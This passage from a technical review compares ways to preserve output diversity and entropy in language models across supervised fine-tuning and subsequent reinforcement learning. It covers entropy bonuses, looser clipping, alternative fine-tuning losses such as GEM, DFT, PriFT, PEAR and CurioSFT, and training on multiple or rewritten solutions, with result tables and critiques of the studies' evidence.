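| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
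|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

In the first column, a correlation close to −1 means that accuracy rose consistently as entropy fell. Only LiveCodeBench comes near that. On most of the mathematics tests, entropy barely predicted accuracy.

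The correlations with pass@64 are more relevant to exploration. They are positive on all five mathematics tests, so higher entropy tended to go with higher coverage, but they are moderate at best and come from a single starting model. The report found that entropy was much more closely related to the diversity of responses, which supports using it as a rough measure of diversity but not to predict accuracy.

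### Entropy bonuses

The traditional way to prevent entropy collapse is to reward the model for being uncertain. With an entropy bonus, training maximises

average reward + α · H,

where H is the policy entropy and the coefficient α sets the strength of the bonus. If α is too small, entropy still collapses, and if it is too large, the bonus outweighs the reward for correct answers.

In early experiments for the Skywork-OR1 models, which start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, He and colleagues compared entropy bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005. The larger coefficient prevented entropy collapse more effectively and gave higher accuracy. But when they later tested five coefficients on a mathematics model that had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning, none kept entropy stable. Cui and colleagues tested four of those five coefficients without prior SFT.

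| Coefficient | Skywork, early test | Skywork, later test | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | – | Entropy fell towards zero | Little effect |
| 0.0005 | – | Entropy rose sharply, model collapsed | – |
| 0.001 | Weaker protection, lower accuracy | Entropy rose sharply, model collapsed | Little effect |
| 0.005 | Better protection, higher accuracy | Entropy rose sharply, model collapsed | Stable entropy, no gain in accuracy |
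| 0.01 | – | Entropy rose sharply, model collapsed | Entropy rose out of control |

The coefficient that worked best in the early Skywork test ruined the model in the later one. A coefficient's effect also depends on the training data. In experiments by He and colleagues with a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another, with all other settings unchanged.

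One reason for this instability is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives one sensible token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Moving to an even split would raise entropy by 0.37. From that even split, moving 5% of the total probability to 100,000 nonsensical tokens, spread evenly among them, would raise entropy by a further 0.74, twice as much. The bonus can therefore reward noise more than useful variety.

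Even a little noise adds up over a long solution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 5,000-token solution contains five such tokens on average. He and colleagues suspect that this noise kept entropy unstable in some of their runs, since the entropy bonus covers the whole vocabulary and may raise the probability of many unintended tokens.

AEnt, a version of the bonus designed for language models, restricts it to a smaller set of tokens. If that set contains only the two sensible tokens in the example, the model can increase its bonus only by balancing their probabilities, not by spreading probability over the other 100,000 tokens. The restriction also limits exploration, because the bonus can't raise the probability of a useful token that SFT has made so unlikely that it falls outside the set.

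He et al. instead adjusted the coefficient during training. They set a target entropy of 0.2, raised the coefficient by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target, and lowered it by the same amount after each step with entropy above it. They applied the bonus only while entropy was below the target. In a run with four updates per batch, where entropy otherwise collapsed, this method kept entropy up and improved accuracy, although entropy still fluctuated. Jin et al. used the same method to hold entropy near its starting level.

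The Skywork experiments began after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's long traces. Training on such traces raised coverage in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, so the experiments don't show whether an entropy bonus can restore diversity to a checkpoint that has lost it through SFT.

A KL penalty can also keep entropy from falling. Cui and colleagues found that it stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. In tests by He and colleagues, it pulled the model back towards the original SFT model in the second stage of training and prevented most of the improvement.

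### Looser clipping and entropy explosion

GRPO limits how much a single batch can change a token's probability. It divides the token's new probability by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2.

The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% never does, because it would have to exceed 100%. Clip-Higher, part of the DAPO training system, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token whose probability rose to the limit in every batch would need about 34 batches to go from 0.1% to 50% under the old limit and about 25 under the new one. The limit has no effect if training makes only one update per batch, because the ratio of new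 to old probability is still 1 when the gradient is computed.

Jin and colleagues found that Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and made entropy rise. Loosening the lower clipping limit to 0.28 instead made entropy fall, because it let training further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens with negative advantages. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster with the usual limits and rise faster with Clip-Higher.

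Cui and colleagues compared Clip-Higher with two methods of their own, which act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance in their formula. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The methods affect between 0.02% and 0.2% of all tokens. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages differ from the recalculated ones by up to 1.3 points.

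| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

Clip-Higher helped early in training, but it later became unstable and accuracy declined. When entropy under ordinary GRPO reached its plateau, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov's gains were much larger for the 32-billion-parameter model, but about two thirds of that model's gain comes from two AIME tests with only 30 problems each. Cui and colleagues also found no clear relationship between accuracy and the level of entropy they maintained, so keeping entropy as high as possible isn't a sensible goal.

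These comparisons used models without a separate SFT stage, but He and colleagues tested Clip-Higher on a distilled model, in runs with four updates per batch. With a suitable clipping limit, it slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy, but entropy still fell faster than with a single update per batch.

On very hard problems, looser clipping can cause the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the model samples almost at random. Qu and colleagues tried a higher upper clipping limit and an entropy bonus on their hard problem set, starting from the original instruction-tuned model. In both cases entropy increased sharply, and the model solved about the same small share of problems as with ordinary GRPO.

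Their explanation for the effect of clipping is that a high limit lets GRPO strongly raise the probability of unlikely tokens in a rare correct rollout, but a few updates aren't enough to teach the model the whole solution. Some of the tokens that gain most are words such as "wait" and "maybe", after which many continuations are plausible. The model also assigns less probability to its usual tokens. Its entropy therefore rises even though it hasn't learned the new solution, and it rises further each time this happens.

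### Strategies that have almost disappeared

Added randomness can help if the model needs only one unlikely choice to use a different method. Suppose a correct approach starts with a word that has a probability of 0.1%, and the model can complete the solution once it has written that word. Raising the probability to 1% increases the chance that the approach appears in a group of eight rollouts from 0.8% to 7.7%. If it appears, GRPO can reinforce it.

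If the method requires five unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the model uses it once in ten billion attempts. Adding enough randomness to make each choice ten times more likely would raise this only to once in 100,000 attempts, and would introduce errors elsewhere in the solution.

Some of the answers that SFT suppresses may still be probable enough to recover. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, ordinary sampling missed many correct answers that were still among a fine-tuned model's four most probable ones. More random sampling could recover such answers if it doesn't make the model's calculations less reliable. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning improved results, up to a point.

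*POPE* uses harder problems, and neither an entropy bonus nor looser clipping helped the model solve more of them. Qu and colleagues also found that training the model to maximise pass@k directly made the results worse. In their version, wrong rollouts receive part of the reward when another rollout in the group is correct. With k set to 4 and one correct rollout in eight, each wrong rollout gets 43% as much reward as the correct one, which weakens the signal from the rare success. If all eight are wrong, there is still no signal.

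Hints worked better because they let the model skip the unlikely first steps. But they require a reference solution and a model that can use it. Qu and colleagues expect that hints may fail on problems where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and that the model may then have to train on the solution itself.

None of these remedies has had the most important test for SFT, which would be to run reinforcement learning, with and without the remedy, from a checkpoint whose outputs SFT has demonstrably made less varied and from a more varied checkpoint of similar accuracy. If the remedy closed the gap in results between the two checkpoints, that would be good evidence that the missing variety had caused it. The SFT checkpoint in *POPE* would have been a natural candidate, but *POPE* reports no run that combines it with hints, an entropy bonus or looser clipping.

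## Fine-tuning losses designed for later reinforcement learning

Developers can also try to preserve variety during SFT by changing the loss. Direct Coverage Optimization and TOFU do this, but the papers that introduced them don't include a reinforcement-learning stage. Several newer losses are meant to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and their developers tested them by running reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

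Most of the newer losses either replace π in the ordinary SFT gradient, π − e, or multiply the whole gradient by a weight. The example used for TOFU can show how these two approaches differ. The demonstrated token has a probability of 90% and one alternative has 10%, so ordinary SFT lowers the alternative's logit in proportion to 0.1.

### GEM

GEM, which Li and colleagues published in August 2024, is the oldest of these losses. It began with two ideas. A training step should take probability only from the model's currently most likely token, rather than from every alternative. Training on a position should stop once the demonstrated token is the most likely one, because greedy decoding would already choose it.

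The general version has the gradient that TOFU borrowed, π_β − e, where π_β(a) ∝ π(a)^(1/β).

With β = 1 this is ordinary SFT, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the two ideas above. In the four-token example, where the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third token is demonstrated, β = 0 changes the logits by −1, 0, +1 and 0. Li and colleagues used β = 0.7 in their main experiments, which changes the logits by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, close to ordinary SFT's −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

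The relative difference grows as the model becomes more confident. When the demonstrated token has 90% probability, GEM pushes the alternative down by 0.04, compared with 0.1 under cross-entropy. At 99%, the figures are 0.0014 and 0.01.

Li and colleagues prove that a model trained with GEM converges to a flatter distribution than the data's. If 70% of demonstrations solve a quadratic equation by factoring and 30% use the quadratic formula, a model trained with β = 0.7 would factor about 64% of the time. The proof assumes that every possible response has some probability in the data, which isn't true of a dataset with one demonstration per prompt. On such a dataset, GEM slows the narrowing, but its loss still favors it.

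The GEM paper mainly tested repeated sampling and forgetting. After three epochs of fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and responses, Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the ordinary SFT loss. On a set of programming problems, both models solved about 33% with one try, but with 100 tries the GEM model solved 82.5% and the ordinary one 75.5%. On six other benchmarks, SFT lowered the average score by 0.3 points with GEM and by 1.5 points with the ordinary loss.

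The programming result is a clean comparison because the two models had equal accuracy but different coverage. However, the GEM model's weights had also moved less from their pretrained values, so the model may have kept more knowledge as well as more variety. Li and colleagues suggested that GEM could help exploration in reinforcement learning but left testing this to future work.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

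Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Light-IF*, trained models to follow instructions with many checkable constraints, such as an exact number of sentences. Their cold start used about 2,000 examples. They found that ordinary SFT also lowered entropy on samples outside the training data, so the loss extends beyond memorised answers and can affect new prompts in reinforcement learning.

Their remedy, Entropy-SFT, gives each demonstrated token a score,

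score = −log p − αH,

where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. With α set to 0.8, they describe training on the 80% of tokens in a batch with the highest scores, although their formula, read literally, keeps only the top 20%. The other tokens contribute nothing to the gradient.

If the model had written the demonstration itself, −log p would equal H on average. A high score therefore means that the model gave the demonstrated token a lower probability than its entropy would suggest. In the four-token example, H is 1.28. The third token, with a probability of 20%, scores 0.58, while the first, with 40%, scores −0.11. Entropy-SFT would be more likely to drop the first token, because the model's probability is spread over several options there and the demonstrated token is already one of the likely ones. Ordinary SFT would have raised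 that token's probability further.

The table shows scores for Qwen3-1.7B on four instruction-following benchmarks. TEA-RL is GRPO with an entropy bonus concentrated on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance in Cui and colleagues' formula.

| SFT loss | RL | SuperCLUE | IFEval | CFBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-SFT | None | 6.5% | 83.6% | 71% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 13.5% | 81.9% | 67% | 32.2% |
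| Entropy-SFT | GRPO | 15.3% | 82.6% | 71% | 34.2% |
| Ordinary | TEA-RL | 16.6% | 84.5% | 68% | 33.3% |
| Entropy-SFT | TEA-RL | 23.1% | 88.3% | 72% | 36.8% |

Entropy-SFT led to higher scores with both kinds of reinforcement learning. But with GRPO, most of its advantage may have existed before reinforcement learning began. On CFBench, for example, the Entropy-SFT model scored 71% both before and after GRPO. Wang, Wen and colleagues don't report the ordinary SFT model's scores before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which model gained more.

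The advantage was larger with TEA-RL on three of the four benchmarks. Preserving variety during SFT may be of little use if reinforcement learning then removes it, but the main results include only one score for each combination.

### Encouraging variety only where several tokens are plausible

*SED-SFT* keeps every token in the loss and adds a penalty at selected positions:

loss = −log p + M · (p − ½)².

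M is 1 if the model's k most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The best setting for the smaller model tested uses k = 2 and a threshold that selects about 30% of positions. The penalty is meant to avoid affecting fixed expressions.

The penalty is lowest when the demonstrated token has a probability of 50%, but training still raises the probability beyond that level. Differentiating the loss shows that the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by (1 − p)(1 + 2p), where p is the token's probability. This factor is 1.12 when p is 20%, 1 at 50% and 0.28 at 90%, so above 50% the probability rises more slowly than it would without the penalty.

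The method can miss positions where the model is choosing between different solutions. Suppose the model is evenly split between exactly two words, one that starts a solution by factoring and one that starts a solution by the formula. Their combined probability is 100%, so with k = 2 the method treats the position like a fixed expression and doesn't protect it. Setting k = 1 would protect the position, but it gave worse results after reinforcement learning.

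### Learning from a less certain copy

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, propose CurioSFT, which trains the model on the demonstrations and on the predictions of a less certain copy of itself. In their tests, an entropy bonus during SFT worked better when it covered only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The model then scored 52.3% on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, compared with 50.4% when the bonus covered all tokens. They concluded that uncertainty about how to continue an argument is useful, but uncertainty about facts is harmful.

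The copy, called the teacher, follows the weights of the model in training with a delay. At each position, CurioSFT raises the teacher's temperature until its entropy has grown by

Δ = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−2(H − 1.2))),

with the temperature kept between 1.1 and 1.5. A position with an entropy of 0.2 should gain about 0.06, and one with an entropy of 2 about 0.42. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a nonsensical token never overtakes a sensible one. The full loss is

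loss = −log π(y) + ½ (log π(y) − log π_teacher(y))².

If y is the demonstrated token, the second term multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1 − log(π(y) / π_teacher(y)). In the example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the method would choose a temperature of about 1.2, and a teacher with the same weights would give the demonstrated token 86%. This weakens the push on the alternative by only about 4%. If the demonstrated token is the one with 10%, the push becomes about a third stronger. CurioSFT changes a single step much less than GEM does, although the delay in the teacher's weights increases the change.

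Wang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They then ran 500 steps of GRPO on the same problems. CurioSFT's lead over ordinary SFT in average accuracy on six benchmarks grew from 2.5 points before reinforcement learning to 5.0 points afterwards.

Ordinary SFT raised entropy in this experiment, from 0.15 in the base model to 0.31, and CurioSFT raised it to 0.43. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and its predictions were very confident before SFT, while DeepSeek-R1's long traces contain many points where the text could continue in different ways.

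### Conflicting results for GEM and DFT

Both of these papers also tested GEM and DFT, another alternative to the ordinary loss. DFT multiplies the ordinary loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token:

loss = −p · log p,

where training treats the first p as a fixed weight. The model therefore learns little from tokens it finds unlikely.

The table gives average accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The first two score columns come from CurioSFT's experiments and the other four from *SED-SFT*. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

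| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | After RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, SFT | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.5% | 53.7% | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 49.3% | 56.2% | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| DFT | 48.4% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| CurioSFT | 51.0% | 58.7% | – | – | – | – |
| SED-SFT | – | – | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% |

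GEM improved the final result by 2.5 points in CurioSFT's experiments but lowered it in the other two sets of experiments. In the *SED-SFT* experiments, DFT produced the best models after SFT but the worst after reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, DFT started reinforcement learning 11 points ahead of ordinary SFT and then gained only 1 point. In CurioSFT's experiments, DFT started level with ordinary SFT and gained slightly more during reinforcement learning.

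The starting models may explain some of the disagreement. In the *SED-SFT* experiments, both models were already instruction-tuned and could solve many of the problems. DFT may have left them largely unchanged, which would explain both the high score after SFT and the small gain from reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage also used only 2,069 problems, selected by how often the Qwen model solved them. CurioSFT's experiments started from a base model and used the full set of 46,000 problems in both stages.

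SED-SFT's advantage on Llama depends heavily on its settings. Six combinations of k and the share of protected positions gave final scores between 34.2% and 37.7%, and two scored below ordinary SFT's 35.7%. The main result uses the best combination, and the researchers compared the combinations on the same benchmarks they used for that result. More than half of the gain comes from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, and a Chinese entrance examination that the researchers ran only once per model.

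### A fixed reference instead of a moving one

DFT calculates its token weights from the model being trained, so they change as the model learns. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates a self-reinforcing loop. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, training makes it more likely, and its weight grows further.

To check this, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and sorted the tokens of 64 other examples into five groups by their initial probability. Probabilities in the highest groups quickly rose close to 100%, while those in the lowest groups fell towards zero. The effect was weaker with ordinary SFT.

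PriFT calculates the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT. In its simplest form, the loss is

loss = −p₀ · log p,

where p₀ is the frozen model's probability for the demonstrated token. Suppose that this token starts at 10% and training raises it to 90%. DFT's weight grows from 0.1 to 0.9, so its push on the remaining alternative is 0.09, nearly as strong as ordinary SFT's. PriFT's weight stays at 0.1, and its push is 0.01.

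Using the frozen model's probabilities instead of the current model's raised pass@16 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 14.8 points. This comparison is unusually informative about coverage because both versions use the same data and the same kind of weight. It also suggests why DFT might leave little output diversity for reinforcement learning to use. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues report that PriFT prepares models better for reinforcement learning than other SFT methods do, improving average accuracy by up to 9.6 points.

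The reference model has to come from before SFT. Freezing a copy already trained with DFT on 2,000 examples substantially reduced the benefit. When the copy was trained further before freezing, the results were worse than with DFT's own weights, which change during training.

A low p₀ can also mean that a token contains something the model needs to learn. In specialised subjects such as medicine, important terms may have low probability because the model has seldom seen them, so PriFT suppresses them. A second version, PriFT-mass, selects tokens by cumulative probability under the frozen model to reduce this problem. But Yue and colleagues saw an advantage in distillation because a teacher's text contains steps the student would almost never produce, and any method that suppresses low-probability tokens works against that advantage.

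### PEAR's suffix weight

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor results after SFT to a mismatch between the demonstrator's distribution and the model's own, not to low diversity. Suppose the demonstrator usually follows step A with steps B and C, but the model would almost never write B or C after A. SFT teaches the model to write A, but during reinforcement learning the model then rarely continues as the demonstrator did.

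Their method, PEAR, therefore weights each token by how plausible the rest of the demonstration is to the model in training. It takes five steps:

1. For each token yₜ, it divides the trained model's probability by the demonstrator's, which gives the likelihood ratio Δₜ = π(yₜ) / π_demo(yₜ).
2. It limits the logarithm of this ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, so the ratio stays between 0.92 and 1.35.
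3. It multiplies the ratios of all the tokens that come later. In a demonstration of T tokens, the suffix weight is Gₜ = 0.999^(T−t) · Δₜ₊₁ · Δₜ₊₂ · … · Δ_T.
4. It limits the logarithm of the weight to between −10 and 5.
5. It multiplies the ordinary loss on token t by the weight.

The ratios come from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Without the limits, a single token to which the demonstrator gave 90% probability and the model gives 1% would divide the weight of every earlier token by 90. With the limits, the same token lowers those weights by only 8%. If 50 such tokens follow, the weight falls to about 0.02, while 17 tokens with the highest allowed ratio raise it to its maximum of about 148. The limits are an important part of the method because, in solutions of several thousand tokens, many early tokens could have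 a weight at one of them.

In PEAR, a token's own probability doesn't affect its weight, so an unlikely first step can be trained at full strength if the model assigns reasonable probability to the steps that follow. This is a major difference from DFT and PriFT. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone, which did worse than ordinary SFT after reinforcement learning on three of four model sizes.

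PEAR requires token probabilities from the model that wrote the demonstrations, and companies with closed models often don't provide them. Zhang and colleagues found that another model's probabilities can be used instead. When they replaced the probabilities from Qwen3-8B, which had written their demonstrations, with those from Qwen3-32B, pass@1 after reinforcement learning was about the same.

### The 19-model comparison

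In the PEAR paper, Zhang and colleagues first compared 19 models trained with different SFT losses and then with the same GRPO reinforcement learning. The training data were about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning considerably changed the models' ranking. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on SynLogic, a collection of computer-generated puzzles.

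| SFT loss | pass@1 after SFT | pass@8 after SFT | pass@128 after SFT | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary, weak KL penalty | 10.0% | 35.0% | – | 42.8% |
| Only tokens above a probability threshold | 20.0% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| Only tokens below a probability threshold | 10.0% | 28.8% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| (1 − p^α) / α | 8.8% | 27.5% | 60.0% | 21.3% |
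| PEAR, first result | 32.5% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 22.5% |
| PEAR, second result | 20.0% | 23.8% | 32.5% | 45.0% |

The model trained only on tokens above a threshold began reinforcement learning 10 points ahead of the one trained with a weak KL penalty and finished more than 30 points behind it. Kang and colleagues had found similar reversals when they varied the data and the number of epochs, but here changing the loss alone was enough to cause one.

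Zhang and colleagues also conclude that pass@k at large k doesn't always preserve the ranking, which would weaken Kang and colleagues' case for pass@64. Their evidence is doubtful. Ordinary SFT had one of the better final scores despite having the lowest pass@128. However, its pass@128 is lower than its pass@8, which is impossible if both scores come from the same model, problems and sampling settings. The first PEAR result has the same fault. Without ordinary SFT and both PEAR results, there are six models with a published pass@128, and the rank correlation between pass@128 and the final score is 0.74. That agrees with Kang and colleagues, although six models are very few.

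The final scores are noisy too. Nearly all are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 test puzzles, and a score of 30% on 80 puzzles has a standard error of about 5 points. Zhang and colleagues list two PEAR results for the same model, one 7.5 points below ordinary SFT and the other 15 points above it, without explaining how they differ. The weak KL penalty did almost as well as the better PEAR result.

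With Qwen3-4B-Base, the loss that used only tokens above a threshold gave the second-best result, 58.8%, although it had been among the worst for the smaller model. PEAR reached 63.8%, compared with 42.5% for ordinary SFT. PEAR was already 22.5 points ahead before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't increase its advantage at this size.

### PEAR's results on new puzzles and mathematics

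PEAR's largest reported gain on logic games comes from a test in which reinforcement learning and evaluation used Enigmata, a different collection of puzzles.

| Model | RL only | Ordinary SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

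The increase from 13.1% to 38.3% is much larger than the gains at the other sizes, which are between 5 and 10 points. PEAR may suit this model especially well, or the ordinary run may have gone badly. SFT with either loss was far better than no SFT, as in other experiments where the base model seldom succeeded.

In mathematics, PEAR's average accuracy after reinforcement learning was 4 to 6 points higher than ordinary SFT's for three of four models. For the fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PEAR averaged 39% and ordinary SFT 14%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the large mismatch between that model and Qwen3-8B, which produced the demonstrations. But the version trained with ordinary SFT solved only 1% of AIME 2024 problems, which is very low for a model that DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning traces. Ordinary SFT had probably damaged the model badly, so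 it is a weak baseline here.

Zhang and colleagues found that PEAR changed the model's weights more than ordinary SFT did, but that reinforcement learning then changed them less. They take this as evidence that PEAR had already moved the model in a direction that suits reinforcement learning. The finding also conflicts with the idea that SFT should change the original model as little as possible.

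### Separating diversity from other effects

The table shows how close each comparison with ordinary SFT comes to varying diversity while holding accuracy fixed.

| SFT loss | Model sizes compared after RL | Accuracy after SFT, relative to ordinary SFT | Measure of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-SFT | 1.7B | Not published | Entropy |
| SED-SFT | 3B and 7B | 0.2 and 1.0 points lower | Overlap between responses |
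| CurioSFT | 4B, 7B and 8B | 0.5 to 2.5 points higher | Entropy, word sequences |
| PEAR | 0.6B to 8B | From 2.5 points lower to 22.5 higher on logic puzzles | None |

SED-SFT has the best-matched comparison. Its two models started reinforcement learning with slightly lower accuracy and more varied responses than the ordinary SFT models, and both finished with higher accuracy. In the same experiments, GEM also produced more varied responses than ordinary SFT on Llama, but the GEM model finished 3 points lower. The researchers measured variety on AIME problems. The Llama models solved about 1% of these after SFT, so the variety in their responses was almost entirely among wrong answers.

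In CurioSFT's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CurioSFT also started nearly level with the one trained with ordinary SFT. It was 0.5 points ahead before reinforcement learning and 2.0 points ahead afterwards. Among the five losses that Wang, Gu and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B both before and after reinforcement learning, entropy after SFT had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the later gain in accuracy. GEM had by far the highest entropy but only the second-largest gain. Five losses are too few to establish a trend, and each loss changed what the model had learned as well as its entropy.

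The main results for Entropy-SFT, SED-SFT, CurioSFT and PEAR give one score per method and no variation between random seeds, so differences of about 2 points are hard to interpret. The choice of baselines also matters, since GEM and DFT ranked differently in two sets of experiments that each compared a new method with both.

PEAR offers a competing explanation for all of these gains. Losses that preserve a model's alternatives may also keep the model closer to text it would write itself. GEM, for example, changed the model's weights less than ordinary SFT did. The better results after reinforcement learning could therefore come from a smaller mismatch, more variety or both. Counting the distinct correct solutions sampled from PEAR and ordinary SFT checkpoints before reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations. If PEAR's checkpoints were no more varied but still learned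 faster, variety could not explain their advantage.

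## Training on several solutions, and on the model's own outputs

Losses such as GEM and PEAR change how a model learns from each demonstration, but developers can also keep the ordinary loss and change the demonstrations. If each prompt comes with several different solutions, the loss is lowest when the model produces them in the same proportions as the data, so even a model that has memorised the data keeps some variety.

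### Games with several best moves

This is easiest to test where a program can list every right answer. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. One variant is played on a 15-cell board, another on the corners of two joined cubes, and the third on a five-by-five grid where players try to form squares. A solver finds all the optimal moves in every game except the last, where it searches only four moves ahead, so its labels for that game are estimates.

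Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on positions from random play. If a position had three optimal moves, one dataset contained it three times, once with each move. The other also contained it three times, but always with the first move on the solver's list. The two datasets therefore had the same positions and number of examples. Each dataset also had a second version that included a written analysis of every legal move before the answer.

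Training on one move per position improved the model's play, especially on positions it had seen, but made its choices far less varied. After training with written analysis, it played almost deterministically. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a better player stops making bad moves. To find out how much, Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy that a given accuracy allows. If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal one with probability p, its entropy in bits is at most

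H_max = h(p) + p · log₂ k + (1 − p) · log₂(n − k),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the move is good or bad, the second is the variety among good moves, and the third is the variety among bad ones. With five legal moves, two of them optimal, and an accuracy of 80%, the terms are 0.72, 0.80 and 0.32, which add up to 1.84 bits. A perfect player could still have 1 bit by alternating between the two optimal moves, while one that always picks the same move has none.

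Models trained on one move fell well below this ceiling, mostly in the first few epochs and before their accuracy was high. Models trained on all optimal moves stayed closer to it. With written analysis, these models kept substantially more entropy than the one-move models in all four games and were about as accurate on the training positions. Without it, they were often less accurate.

The gap to the ceiling overstates the loss of useful variety. A model that repeats the same bad move also falls below the ceiling, because the third term counts variety among mistakes. Sha and colleagues also estimated entropy from eight samples per position, which gives values that are too low. Four equally likely moves have an entropy of 2 bits, but an estimate from eight samples averages about 1.7 bits.

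Raising the sampling temperature couldn't undo the narrowing. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the original model's entropy by 0.73, but increased the entropy of the model trained on one move by only 0.09. If a model gives one move 10,000 times the probability of another at a temperature of 1, it still gives it about 1,200 times the probability at a temperature of 1.3.

This is unusually clean evidence that training on only one answer per prompt causes part of the narrowing, because the datasets differed only in which optimal moves they contained. Sha and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning afterwards, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra variety would have helped there.

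### Rewriting correct solutions

Nobody can list every correct solution to a word problem, but a program can derive new ones from an existing solution. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called EquivAug and then ran reinforcement learning.

A language model converts a written GSM8K solution into a single arithmetic expression. In one example, a man writes six pages a week to each of two friends, and his total for the year is ((3 × 2) × 2) × 52. A program then rewrites the expression using rules of algebra, such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. Here it could regroup the expression as (3 × 2) × (2 × 52), so that the last step is 6 × 104. After a solver confirms that the result is still 624, a language model writes the new version in words. For FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the method rewrites the premises in equivalent forms so that a theorem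 prover finds a different proof. The solver checks the symbols but not the final wording.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared EquivAug with three other sets of solutions to the same problems: the original solutions, paraphrases of them by another model, and correct solutions that the model had sampled itself. They measured diversity by comparing the meaning of the individual steps in five sampled solutions. The table shows results on GSM8K for two of their three models.

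| Solutions used in SFT | Qwen2.5-1.5B, diversity | After SFT | After RL | Llama-3.1-8B, diversity | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.113 | 55.9% | 76.9% | 0.095 | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| The model's own | 0.082 | 55.7% | 74.4% | 0.062 | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.032 | 62.3% | 74.5% | 0.105 | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| EquivAug | 0.120 | 61.7% | 77.0% | 0.110 | 67.8% | 76.4% |

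The comparison with paraphrases is the most informative because both datasets had about 30,000 examples. On GSM8K, models trained on paraphrases scored 0.6 to 4.4 points higher after SFT at all three sizes, but the EquivAug models scored 0.2 to 2.4 points higher after reinforcement learning. This suggests that varying the steps prepares a model for reinforcement learning better than varying the wording.

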